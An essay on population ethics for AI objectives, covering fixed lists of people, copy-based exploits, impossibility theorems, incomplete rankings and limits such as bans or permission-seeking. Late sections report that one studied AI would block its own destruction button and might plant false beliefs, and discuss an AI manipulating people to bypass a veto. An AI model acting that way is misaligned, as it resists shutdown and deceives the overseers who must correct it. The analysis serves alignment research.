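Yudkowsky's original proposal leaves it to the extrapolated majority to decide whether to include chimpanzees. The Arbital account gives two reasons not to include all mammals from the start. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals. But both reasons would also justify a list containing only the people who build the AI. The reason for including the rest of humanity is partly political. Other people, unlike animals and the dead, can support the project, tolerate it or fight over it, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that they might all accept.

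Babies and people in uncontacted tribes can't object either, but they are on the list. The Arbital account answers that they will live in the resulting future, that their relatives might be offended if the AI ignored them, and that leaving out powerless living people seems much worse than leaving out dead ones. These are reasonable answers, but the first also applies to children born the day after the list closes.

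A commenter on the account doubts that everyone would settle on this boundary. A rich person might want weights to reflect present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter therefore thinks equal weights are an odd way to avoid conflict.

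Leaving newcomers off the list could be disastrous for them. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that if most people were selfish, their extrapolated wishes might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them. He was reluctant to rule this out in advance, because designers who adjust the result until they like it might as well impose their own values. In the later account, extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the project vote yes or no on the result. If they vote no, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

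Including everyone can also give too much power to people who want to hurt others. Thomas Cederborg found this problem in Nick Bostrom's bargaining procedure, which the account had suggested for settling disagreements. If bargaining fails, a randomly chosen person gets their way. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1, the others expect $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$ without a deal. Because this is worse than nothing, they would give up the entire future to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

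### Longer lists

Including dead people in a fixed list of humans matters only for some scores. If the score is welfare or empowerment, the AI can't do anything for the dead, so including them adds the same amount to every outcome's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the score is preference satisfaction, the preferences of the dead can outweigh those of the living. Forty dead villagers who wanted no bridge over the river would count for more than ten living villagers who want one, if all felt equally strongly.

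If "all humans ever" includes people not yet born, the list isn't fixed, and the AI can lengthen it by bringing about more births. A list of all sentient beings has the same problem unless it closes on a particular date. Without a closing date, every sentient being the AI creates joins the list, and the objective becomes a plain sum again. A list that closes today protects existing animals, but the AI may have to give insects most of the resources if insects turn resources into welfare more efficiently than people do. Whoever draws up the list must also decide which animals are sentient, and a mistake would be permanent after the closing date.

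### Multiplying before the list closes

Listing eight billion people by name is impractical, so a list of living people needs a membership test, such as being human and alive on a given day. Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* shows how somebody could exploit the test. In 2045, Dr. Evil learns that a rival project will start CEV in a week. He can scan his brain and run it on a computer, so he decides to make a trillion copies of himself, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He has storage for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but nearly identical files compress well. He gives each copy a slightly different experience, in case exact duplicates count only once, and stores all trillion in a compressed archive.

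In the ten-person example, suppose one person makes ninety copies of himself before the list closes, each needing as much as he does. The AI then divides the 1,000 units equally among a hundred beings. He and his copies get 910 units, and each of the other nine people drops from 0.8 to 0.29. The AI is still following its objective, because all hundred were on the list before it closed.

Someone could also do this by accident. A commenter on the story imagines a scientist who splits into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses and plans to merge them once one copy finds the answer. If the list closes before they merge, the scientist's values dominate the future.

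An earlier closing date would exclude recent copies. The commenter Alexandros suggested the date CEV was first proposed, before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. That would leave out everyone born since 2004. Another commenter asked why a population from 2000 would be fairer than one from 1900, when some groups had grown much faster than others in between, and why those gains were more legitimate than Dr. Evil's. Gunnar_Zarncke answered that deliberate changes in numbers shouldn't count. Jiro replied that nobody proposes to add a few million Carthaginians to make up for those the Romans killed. People could also exploit a future closing date by killing their rivals before it arrives.

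Counting all possible humans would make the number of copies irrelevant. But Dai pointed out that the AI would then need a definition that distinguishes human minds from other possible minds. If it counted every mind close enough to some prototype, whoever chose the prototype could largely determine the result. Using the average of all existing humans as the prototype would let Dr. Evil's copies shift the average.

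A better defence may be to give each original person one share, which any copies must divide, instead of counting individuals. Gunnar_Zarncke compared the problem to an inheritance, in which children born after the death may receive only part of their parent's portion. With shares, the nine other people keep their 100 units each, however often the tenth copies himself. The designer needs reliable records of who was an original and a rule for scoring a share with several owners. If the AI averages the owners' scores, it can gain by deleting the copies that are worst off.

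Once the list is fixed, the AI still has to decide which living beings are the people on it. If the test for being Ann is having Ann's memories, the AI can put those memories into a newcomer that scores 0.9 on 1 unit and let the original Ann die. If everyone with her memories counts separately, it can make a thousand Anns and reach a total of 900, as it did with the plain sum. Requiring Ann's original body would prevent both, but she would then no longer count if she moved her mind onto a computer.

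## Leaving some populations unranked

A fixed list, a sum, an average and a critical level all give every possible world a number, so an AI with any of these objectives can rank any two worlds, even if no being lives in both. A designer could instead leave some pairs of worlds unranked. The case for doing so starts from a series of proofs that every complete ranking of populations violates at least one condition that most people find hard to deny.

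### What every complete ranking gives up

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved many of these results. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest, which involves four conditions:

- *Quality.* Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
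- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, that population is better.
- *Inequality aversion.* If some people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for all of them to share a level in between, even one only slightly above the lower level.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off while also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.

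Suppose that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, that a hundred people at level 100 are the excellent population in the quality condition, and that a million badly off people are enough for inequality aversion. Now consider four populations:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| Small | 100 people at level 100 |
| Mixed | The same 100 people at level 101, and a million others at level 1 |
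| Twos | 1,000,100 people at level 2 |
| Threes | 1,000,100 people at level 3 |

Small is at least as good as Threes, by quality. Threes is better than Twos, by egalitarian dominance, and Twos is at least as good as Mixed, by inequality aversion. So Small is better than Mixed. But Mixed is Small with everyone better off and a million worthwhile lives added, so dominance addition implies that Mixed is not worse than Small.

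A plain sum violates quality, because the total is about three million in Threes and only 10,000 in Small. An average violates dominance addition, because it falls from 100 in Small to about 1 in Mixed. A critical level of, say, 5 also violates dominance addition.

Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion will be happy to drop quality. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces it with a weaker condition. Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding some number of lives of terrible suffering together with any number of lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism breaks even this condition, since enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. Arrhenius keeps egalitarian dominance and adds three other conditions:

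- A slight loss to one person can be worth accepting if it lets enough others have excellent lives instead of poor ones.
- A slight loss to a better-off person can be worth accepting if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- Adding people with lives worth living is never worse than adding some particular number of people who suffer.

No ranking meets all five conditions. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter proofs of the theorems and corrects an apparent problem in one of them.

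Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. Knutsson disagrees that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He points out that some people assume one being's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Anyone who denies this can reject the condition about slight losses to one person, which applies even when that person is already suffering.

### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion matters so much

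Theorists usually abandon the plain sum to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that the rival theories don't really avoid it. They consider adding people to a population that the choice doesn't otherwise affect. Suppose ten people at −10 already exist, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a point above zero. Adding the ten happy people raises the average to −0.5, while adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01. Average utilitarianism therefore favours adding the 10,000 people with barely positive lives, whereas total utilitarianism favours adding the ten happy ones.

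Spears and Budolfson prove that a large family of rules, including averages and variable-value rules, has even worse implications. For some existing population, each of these rules ranks adding many terrible lives and many barely worthwhile ones above adding excellent lives. A broader version, which also counts tiny benefits to existing people, covers every complete ranking that they know economists to have defended. They conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion can't help anyone choose between theories.

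In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), 29 researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Spears, Budolfson, Greaves and Ng, similarly hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, which they think has received too much attention. Their position makes the plain sum easier to defend as a moral theory, but it doesn't help the ten people in the example, who still get nothing if the AI can make newcomers that each need 1 unit and score 0.9.

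### Objectives with built-in uncertainty

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for the designers of a high-stakes AI system to choose which condition to drop when there is so little agreement about it. Having the system learn its objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. People asked to compare Small with Threes, Threes with Twos, and so on may well give circular answers, and the system would have to override at least one of them. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open instead.

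One way is to let the objective classify a pair of worlds as incomparable. Eckersley proves that doing this for a single pair is never enough. If an AI left only Small and Mixed unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that Small is better. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons open. Even then, it doesn't fully meet the conditions, because an unranked pair fails any condition that requires one population to be "at least as good" as another. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also covers incomplete rankings and rules them out. Eckersley claims that leaving a comparison open is a milder failure than getting it backwards.

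The other way is to have the AI assign probabilities to comparisons, such as a 70% chance that one world is better than another. Eckersley proves that if the conditions form a circle of $n$ comparisons, at least one condition has at least a $1/n$ probability of being broken. For the four populations above, that probability is at least 25%.

How much protection this gives depends on how the AI acts on the probabilities. Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the AI takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Suppose an AI gives 60% probability to the plain sum and 40% to a fixed list of the ten people. Creating a thousand newcomers then has a 60% chance of being the best plan, and an equal division among the ten has a 40% chance. The lead is 20 percentage points, so the AI asks for supervision if the required margin is 30 points,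 but if the margin is 10, it creates the newcomers and the ten people starve.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. The example suggests that uncertainty alone isn't enough to ensure this, and that the margin must also be wide.

### Person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

Eckersley leaves comparisons open because people disagree about them. Some philosophers think that certain comparisons have no answer. They start from Jan Narveson's slogan, quoted in Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Many people share this attitude. They want safer roads to save drivers' lives, and they don't count the children those drivers will later have as a further benefit.

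Narveson's slogan fits with *person-affecting views*, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. On such a view, a newcomer's happiness doesn't make the world better unless existing is better for the newcomer than never existing. The simplest objective of this kind would rank two worlds only when exactly the same beings live in both.

That objective runs into the *non-identity problem*, which is that our choices often determine which people will exist, so a bad choice may be worse for nobody. When Parfit's woman chooses whether to wait a few months to conceive, she determines the identity of only one child, but large policies determine the identity of everyone born after a certain time. Suppose an AI is choosing between two energy plans, one of which would leave the people of 2300 sick and poor. The plans also change where people work and whom they meet, so the two possible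 populations of 2300 would have no one in common. The AI couldn't rank the healthy future above the sick one. According to *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology*, Parfit rejected the principle behind this result, that an outcome can't be worse if it would be worse for no one.

Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, proposes a way to avoid the problem. He objects that ordinary total utilitarianism treats people as containers for happiness, valuing their happiness because it improves the world and not because it is good for them. But he also thinks we can be impartial about who the people are, so he ranks populations of the same size by their total happiness, even if they have no members in common. The woman should therefore wait, since she has one child either way.

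Bader holds that populations of different sizes are incomparable. To say that existing is better for someone than not existing, we would have to compare two lives, and a person who never exists has no life to compare. This view therefore leaves two of the four earlier comparisons unranked, Small with Threes and Small with Mixed, which is the fewest that Eckersley's proof allows.

Since the view ranks populations of equal size by their totals, it can still favour replacement. If the dead no longer count as part of the population, ten newcomers who each score 0.9 on 1 unit total 9, which is better than the original ten people's total of 8. If the dead still count, the comparison is between twenty beings and ten, which the view does not rank. This matches Hong's verdict that strict person-affecting views count replacement as neither better nor worse.

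Future children are less well protected. Suppose the ten people want to have ten children. If all twenty share the units, each scores 0.67, for a total of 13.3. If the AI prevents the births and makes ten newcomers instead, the total is about 17. Both worlds contain twenty beings, so the world with the newcomers is better. An AI that avoided every option with a better alternative could leave the population at ten, but it couldn't let the children be born if it could make the newcomers instead.

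### Why adding someone can't be exactly neutral

Broome shows that adding a happy person cannot always be exactly as good as not adding them. Suppose that adding Clara at level 1 and adding her at level 2 are each exactly as good as not adding her. Then the two must be exactly as good as each other. But adding her at level 2 is better, because it is better for Clara and no worse for anybody else.

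If adding people is neutral over a range of levels of wellbeing, the worlds with and without them must therefore be incomparable, not equal. Broome's example of incomparability is Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Neither choice was clearly better, but they weren't equally good. One world can be better than another even if both are incomparable with a third, so the argument about Clara no longer leads to a contradiction.

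Broome raises a further problem. Suppose a man is at level 8. Adding a woman at level 2 without affecting him is neutral, so the result isn't worse than leaving her out. Now move the man down to 6 and the woman up to 7. This is an improvement, because their total rises from 10 to 13 and they are more nearly equal. So the final world isn't worse than the one where the man lived alone at level 8. But the only differences between those two worlds are that the man has lost 2 points, which is bad, and that the woman exists, which was supposed to be neutral. Something bad and something neutral should add up to something bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out both harms and benefits.

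In a later essay, *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that climate change could kill around 7 million people a year by 2100 if the world does little to slow it. Climate change will also affect how many people are born, and such changes build up over the generations. If adding and removing future people is neutral in the greedy way, all these deaths might not make the outcome worse. Broome thinks this is absurd and concludes that at most one level of welfare can be neutral. A designer who accepts this is back to a single critical level, and setting it high enough to exclude high-scoring newcomers would also make adding ordinary people count as a loss.

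*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that neutrality is defensible if interpreted correctly. One possible defence is that greediness, the capacity of a neutral addition to cancel a harm, is normal when options are incomparable. Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and his choice would probably have been just as hard if joining had required an expensive train ticket. This makes greediness less puzzling, but a designer still has to worry about how much harm it can cancel.

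An objective that leaves some populations unranked may not count killing all ten people in the example as worse than leaving them alone. Suppose it calculates the critical-level total for every critical level from 0 to 1, and ranks one world above another only if its total is higher at every level. Eckersley mentions a related theory of Broome's, with a vague neutral level, as one that seems to leave enough comparisons open. Suppose the AI kills all ten people and creates nine newcomers who score 0.9. If the dead stay in the sum at 0, the deaths subtract 8 points. At a critical level of 0, the newcomers add 8.1, so the total rises by 0.1. At a critical level of 1, they subtract 0.9, so the total falls by 8.9. Because the total rises at one level and falls at another, the objective doesn't rank either world above the other. With only eight newcomers, the total would fall at every level, so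 the objective would count the killing as worse.

Starting the range at 0.5 instead of 0 raises the number of newcomers needed to 20. If it starts at 0.9, no number is enough, but then a child who would score 0.8 counts as a loss at every level in the range.

### What an AI would do with unranked options

An AI with a complete ranking can look for an option at least as good as all the others. If the ranking is incomplete, there may be no such option. Bader suggests instead choosing any option that no alternative beats.

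Suppose the AI uses Bader's ranking, the dead stay in the population, and each newcomer again needs 1 unit and scores 0.9. For each number of newcomers from 0 to 1,000, there is a best way to divide the remaining units among the ten people. These 1,001 plans have different population sizes, so none beats another. The AI gains nothing by creating newcomers, but it may still create a thousand and leave the ten people with nothing. With a fixed list, it would count that as a loss.

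What happens to the ten people then depends on how the AI picks from the plans. Eckersley lists several possibilities and considers none of them ideal:

- *Choosing at random.* About half of the plans leave each of the ten people with fewer than 50 units.
- *Searching for a clearly better option.* The AI will never find one, because no plan beats a plan for a different number of beings.
- *Doing nothing.* This protects the ten people if "nothing" means leaving their units alone. It is less clear what it means for an AI that already runs their power grid.
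- *Asking people.* This is probably the safest choice, but nearly every large decision affects how many people will be born, so the AI would have to ask about nearly everything.
- *Treating all the options as equally good.* Any minor goal could then settle the matter. If the designers had also told the AI to save a little electricity, it would pick whichever plan used the least.

A series of permitted choices can also lead to a result that the AI ranks as worse than the starting point. Suppose the ten people have 100 units each and score 0.8.

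1. The AI considers making 500 newcomers. This would leave each of the ten with 50 units and a score of 0.67, but the population would be larger, so the two worlds are incomparable. The AI may go ahead, and it turns 500 units into hardware that nobody can turn back.
2. Before switching any newcomers on, the AI considers cancelling them. The worlds with and without the newcomers are again incomparable, so it may cancel.

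Only the original ten people now exist, but each has dropped from 0.8 to 0.67. This is a loss by the AI's own ranking, since the population is the same size and its total has fallen from 8 to 6.7, yet neither choice broke the rule.

An AI that compared complete plans in advance would avoid this, because building the hardware and then abandoning it is worse than never building it. But an AI may learn of new options halfway through a plan. It could also keep a record of the options it has turned down, and refuse to end up with anything worse than one of them. Eckersley suggests that systems with incomplete comparisons may need records of past choices. Here the record would stop the AI from cancelling the newcomers, because a world with only the ten people at 0.67 is worse than the one it gave up. The AI would have to switch on some or all of the 500 only because it had already spent the ten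 people's resources on the hardware.

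## Limits placed outside the total

A designer could also keep the plain sum and restrict what the AI may do to raise it. The designer could ban the AI from creating beings, require it to get existing people's approval first, or build it so that it doesn't always choose the highest total. The incentive to create beings at people's expense arises only when all four conditions given earlier hold, so a restriction that reliably rules out one of them is enough to remove it.

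### A ban on creating beings

A ban targets the first condition, that the AI can affect who exists. If the AI obeys it, the ten people keep their 100 units each. Ordinary children still count in full, which they don't under a high critical level or a fixed list.

It is hard to say what counts as creating someone, because even a ferry timetable affects which passengers meet, and so which children are born. If a ban on creating new beings covered every act that changes who exists, the AI couldn't publish any timetable.

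The ban could instead cover only acts that increase the number of births, but then the designers need a baseline for measuring the increase. Suppose an AI runs a town's housing and can build either family houses or studio flats. The town will have more children if the AI builds the houses, but neither choice is the obvious baseline. The designers could allow the houses if the AI would have built them without counting the future children's scores. That rule is workable, but it amounts to choosing by a fixed list and has all the same drawbacks.

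A ban on beings that the AI makes itself, for example by running a program, would not affect the houses. But newcomers raise the total no matter who makes them. If one of the ten people would happily run a thousand newcomers, the AI could give her all 1,000 units and let her run them.

Simulated minds are a problem for a ban on creating new beings. An AI may plan by simulating the people its plans would affect, and a detailed enough simulation might itself be a being. If the ban covers such simulations, the AI has to use cruder models and will make more mistakes about real people. If the ban exempts them, the AI can fill its computers with simulations it doesn't need for planning, just to raise the total.

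Copies are no easier to classify. Suppose a woman has moved her mind onto a computer and the AI restores her from a backup after a fire. Most people would probably call that medical care. But if the AI restores the backup while she is still running, there are two of her. Designers would also have to decide whether the AI creates someone when it stores a mind that has never run, or only when somebody switches it on.

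In the discussion of *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, one commenter wanted firm rules for a powerful AI, partly because it might decide that dogs produce more utility with less effort than people do. Another replied that rules would have to capture human values as accurately as an objective would have to, since one missing rule could lead to a horrible future. The reply is convincing here because the AI in the ten-person example gains 892 points by finding a single exception.

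Limits can also be too strict. A third commenter suggested ranking options first by how immoral they are, with killing in mind, and using the total only to break ties. The objection was that, outside toy examples, tiny differences in the probability of killing would override everything else. An absolute ban on creation has the same flaw. Suppose one plan feeds the ten people well but carries a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally creating a being, while another leaves them hungry but carries a slightly smaller risk. The AI would choose the second plan. If the ban ignored risks below 0.1%, the AI could take a million actions, each with a risk just under that limit, and create nearly a thousand beings on average.

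A fixed penalty avoids both results. If the objective subtracts 1 point for every being the AI makes, adding one that scores 0.9 lowers the total, while a child born to human parents still adds its full score. But the penalty has to exceed the highest score that any being the AI could make would reach, and the designers still have to define which beings count as made by the AI.

### What existing people want

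The commenter who suggested ranking options by how immoral they are also thought that creating new agents should never be the AI's job, and that all existing moral agents should share responsibility for it. Ghatanathoah developed a related idea from Parfit's example of a drug addict. Satisfying the addict's cravings doesn't improve his life, because he would rather never have had them. Ghatanathoah applies the same reasoning to a whole population. People have preferences about how many new beings there should be and what they should be like, and on this view, creating a being against those preferences makes the world worse, however satisfied the being is.

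Once the being exists, its wants matter. A torture victim would rather never have acquired the desire for the torture to stop, but stopping it is still good. An AI that had made a thousand unwelcome newcomers should not neglect them, and it couldn't put things right by deleting them. Ghatanathoah describes an unwelcome being as a debt that killing it doesn't repay. This view modifies Singer's ledger and avoids its implication that even welcome, happy children make the world slightly worse.

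The proposal breaks the second condition, that newcomers enter the sum, but only for unwelcome newcomers. A child whose birth people welcome still counts.

Another forum user objected that enough satisfaction should make up for the harm. If making someone an addict does $x$ units of harm and each dose does $y$ units of good, more than $x/y$ doses would produce a net gain. Ghatanathoah replied that Parfit's addict already has a lifetime's supply and is no better off. The objector then asked about wants with no upper limit, such as a wish for as many paperclips as possible. Ghatanathoah answered that no amount of satisfaction could make it good to create such a being, but that doing so isn't infinitely bad. Ghatanathoah didn't know how to measure how bad it is.

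An AI needs a number for the harm of creating an unwelcome newcomer. Suppose the newcomer uses 1 unit and grows food worth 50 for the ten people, which raises their total by about 0.08. The AI creates the newcomer despite their objections if the harm counts as 0.05, but not if it counts as 0.1.

The objector also asked about the origin of life, when nobody yet had preferences about who should exist and so no new being could have been welcome. Ghatanathoah answered that the first creatures violated nobody's preferences and so got a "free pass". That is harmless as an account of the distant past, but it suggests a way around the rule. If only the wishes of those alive at the time count, an AI could kill the ten people first and then create its thousand newcomers with nobody left to object.

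To prevent this, the rule has to count the wishes of people who have died. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* outlines several positions preference utilitarians might take on past preferences and argues that each creates new problems. One problem here would be that people long dead could prevent the creation of digital minds that everyone alive wanted.

The strength of people's preferences about new beings is also unclear. In another exchange, Ghatanathoah argued that it is better to have a child who wants to be a scientist or an artist than one who only wants heroin, even if the second would be more satisfied. A critic thought this was because the first child would do more for other people. Ghatanathoah then compared people whose interests benefit nobody else. The critic still preferred someone who thought about what he watched all day to someone who watched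 passively, but would have given up that preference for about ten dollars.

If such preferences were simply added to the sum, even strong ones would be outweighed. The ten people's scores total 8 and can't fall below zero, so they can drop by at most 8, while the newcomers add 900. The preferences therefore have to work as a veto, and the designers have to decide who holds it. If one objection is enough, a single person can stop a couple from having a child. If a majority decides, six people could approve newcomers that take everything from the other four. If newcomers can vote, the first eleven could outvote the original ten.

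An AI that can change people's minds can get round any of these rules. Suppose all ten people object to newcomers, and making them all approve takes 900 units. The remaining 100 units would make a hundred newcomers, for a total of 90, so the AI would still do much better by altering the people. Ghatanathoah anticipated a version of this problem in which someone also changes people's preferences about their own preferences. He answered it with general moral rules about which creatures it is good to create. The AI can't change those rules by persuasion, because they don't depend on what anyone currently wants, but the designers would have to write them.

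The designers could also go by what people wanted before the AI influenced them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating new satisfied preferences. On these views, manipulating somebody's attitudes can be worse for her even if she ends up more satisfied. An AI that followed such a view would have less reason to alter the ten people. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A woman might oppose digital minds at twenty and, after years of friendship with several, want more of them at sixty. If she has used an AI every day in between, it may be impossible to tell how much of the change the AI caused.

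### Softened maximisation

A designer might instead make the AI less single-minded. The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe chooses partly at random, giving each action $a$ a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the AI expects if it takes action $a$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI favours better actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss using a choice rule of this form to model human behaviour. When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one.

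Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta$ finite because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power and the AI's model of the world may be wrong. An AI that pushed the measure as high as possible might badly damage whatever the measure leaves out. They don't recommend a particular value of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5, an action that is one bit better than another is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely, and one that is two bits better is 1,024 times as likely.

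Suppose an AI uses this rule with the plain sum in place of $Q$, and is choosing between an equal division among the ten people and the best plan that includes newcomers:

| Cost of one newcomer | Best total with newcomers | Gain over equal division | How many times as likely, with $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.27 | 0.27 | About 2.5 |
| 100 | 11.75 | 3.75 | About 450,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 82 | More than $10^{123}$ |
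| 1 | 900 | 892 | More than $10^{1342}$ |

When newcomers require 300 units, the AI leaves the people alone more than a quarter of the time, which an ordinary maximiser would never do. When they require 1 unit, the softening makes no practical difference. The plan with the higher total is more likely for any positive $\beta$, so softening never reverses the incentive, and it breaks none of the four conditions.

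Lowering $\beta$ far enough to protect people makes the AI useless to them. $\beta$ would have to be about 0.001 for the plan with a thousand newcomers to be only twice as likely as the equal division. But feeding the ten people raises the total by 8 points over wasting all the units, so the AI would be only about 0.6% more likely to feed them than to let them starve.

The number of options matters too. Under this rule, adding options doesn't change how likely one plan is relative to another, so the probabilities of near-duplicate plans add up. If the AI considers a thousand slightly different plans for making newcomers and one for leaving people alone, and all have the same total, it leaves people alone about once in a thousand times. Choosing repeatedly also makes an irreversible choice more likely. An AI with a 1% chance each day of taking everyone's resources for newcomers would have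 about a 97% chance of doing so within a year.

Heitzig and Potham's own measure rewards removing people instead of adding them. If their AI looked only one moment ahead and $\beta$ was 5, it would be 100,000 times as likely to choose a world with only one of ten equally powerful people as a world with all ten.

They also mention using the measure as a floor. The AI would help whoever it works for, as long as total human power never fell below its present level. They warn that there may be no available action that meets this requirement. A floor gives the AI no reason to go higher, so it removes the reward for making newcomers. But a floor of 8 on the plain sum wouldn't protect the ten people. If the AI's user wanted their resources, the AI could make nine newcomers with 9 units, reach a total of 8.1, and give the user the other 991 units. To protect them, the floor would have to apply to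 each existing person separately.

### Asking before irreversible choices

An AI that is unsure about population ethics could ask people before it does anything it can't undo. The AI could then affect who exists only with their permission, so the first condition does not hold for as long as they refuse.

Heitzig and Potham show that their objective can give an AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In their example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B but names the wrong one 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1%. The AI does best by asking for confirmation once and starting again if the two answers disagree. This reduces the chance that it does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. The AI still obeys in the end, because otherwise the person could never get what she wanted.

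Asking people to confirm their answers catches mistakes, but a person who hasn't worked out what she thinks about creating new beings will probably give the same answer twice. An AI that is certain that the plain sum is the right objective also has no reason to ask, since no answer could change which plan has the highest total.

Uncertainty about whether newcomers count gives the AI a reason to ask people before creating them, though often a weak one. Suppose the AI thinks it is as likely that newcomers count as that only the ten existing people do, and that people's answer would settle the matter. Creating a thousand newcomers without asking has an expected score of 450. If asking is free, the expected score rises to 454, because the AI can still divide the units equally when the answer is no. If asking uses up nine or more of the 1,000 units, the AI expects a higher score from going ahead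 without asking. Designers would therefore need a separate rule that makes the AI ask even when its calculation favors going ahead.

People also need to be able to enforce a refusal. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. In most cases the AI allows the pause but prevents its own destruction, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without. The AI keeps the pause button working only if her chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven. Heitzig and Potham also expect that their AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if this helped people reach their goals. An AI that stood to gain 892 points from newcomers would have a much stronger reason to influence the answer.

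### Norms agreed for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop the sum and have developers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards. There would be many systems with different standards instead of a single powerful AI that serves humanity's combined preferences. An AI that runs a power grid, for example, would have to keep homes supplied at a fair price. Creating beings that are easy to supply would not help it meet that standard, because the standard is not a total that new beings could raise.

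This breaks the second condition more thoroughly than a fixed list does, and it doesn't require the AI to rank every possible population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise any single quantity, and that designers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only within a limited task. They offer this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

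They prefer to settle disagreements through agreement between individuals, which also gives less weight to how many people benefit. Each of the ten people could reasonably reject a plan that starves them, even if it added another thousand satisfied newcomers. In a sum, the newcomers' satisfaction would outweigh that objection.

Ryan Lowe and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Heitzig, extended this line of work in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which calls for aligning institutions along with AI systems and for using richer models of people's values. Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticise this kind of approach because it seems to require an AI to understand a great deal about what human values mean. Their own measure relies mostly on what people are able to do. The criticism has some merit, since "a fair price" is harder to define than the number of rooms someone can reach. But Heitzig and Potham's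 AI also needs a model of social norms to predict how people will behave, and they say that systems based on language models already understand such norms.

A larger difficulty is that somebody still has to decide whether to create new beings. If a government gives an AI the job of planning how many digital minds a city should run, that decision becomes part of the AI's role, and the people negotiating its standards may disagree about population ethics as much as philosophers do. Minds that don't exist yet can't take part in the negotiation, and the negotiators would also have to decide whether existing digital minds can.

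Separate standards can also together produce a result nobody chose. Suppose one AI sells electricity to whoever pays most, another rents out computers, and a third helps customers copy their digital assistants. Each follows the norms for its role, and none gains anything from a larger population. If the copies can earn more from a kilowatt-hour than the ten people can, the people could still lose their electricity.
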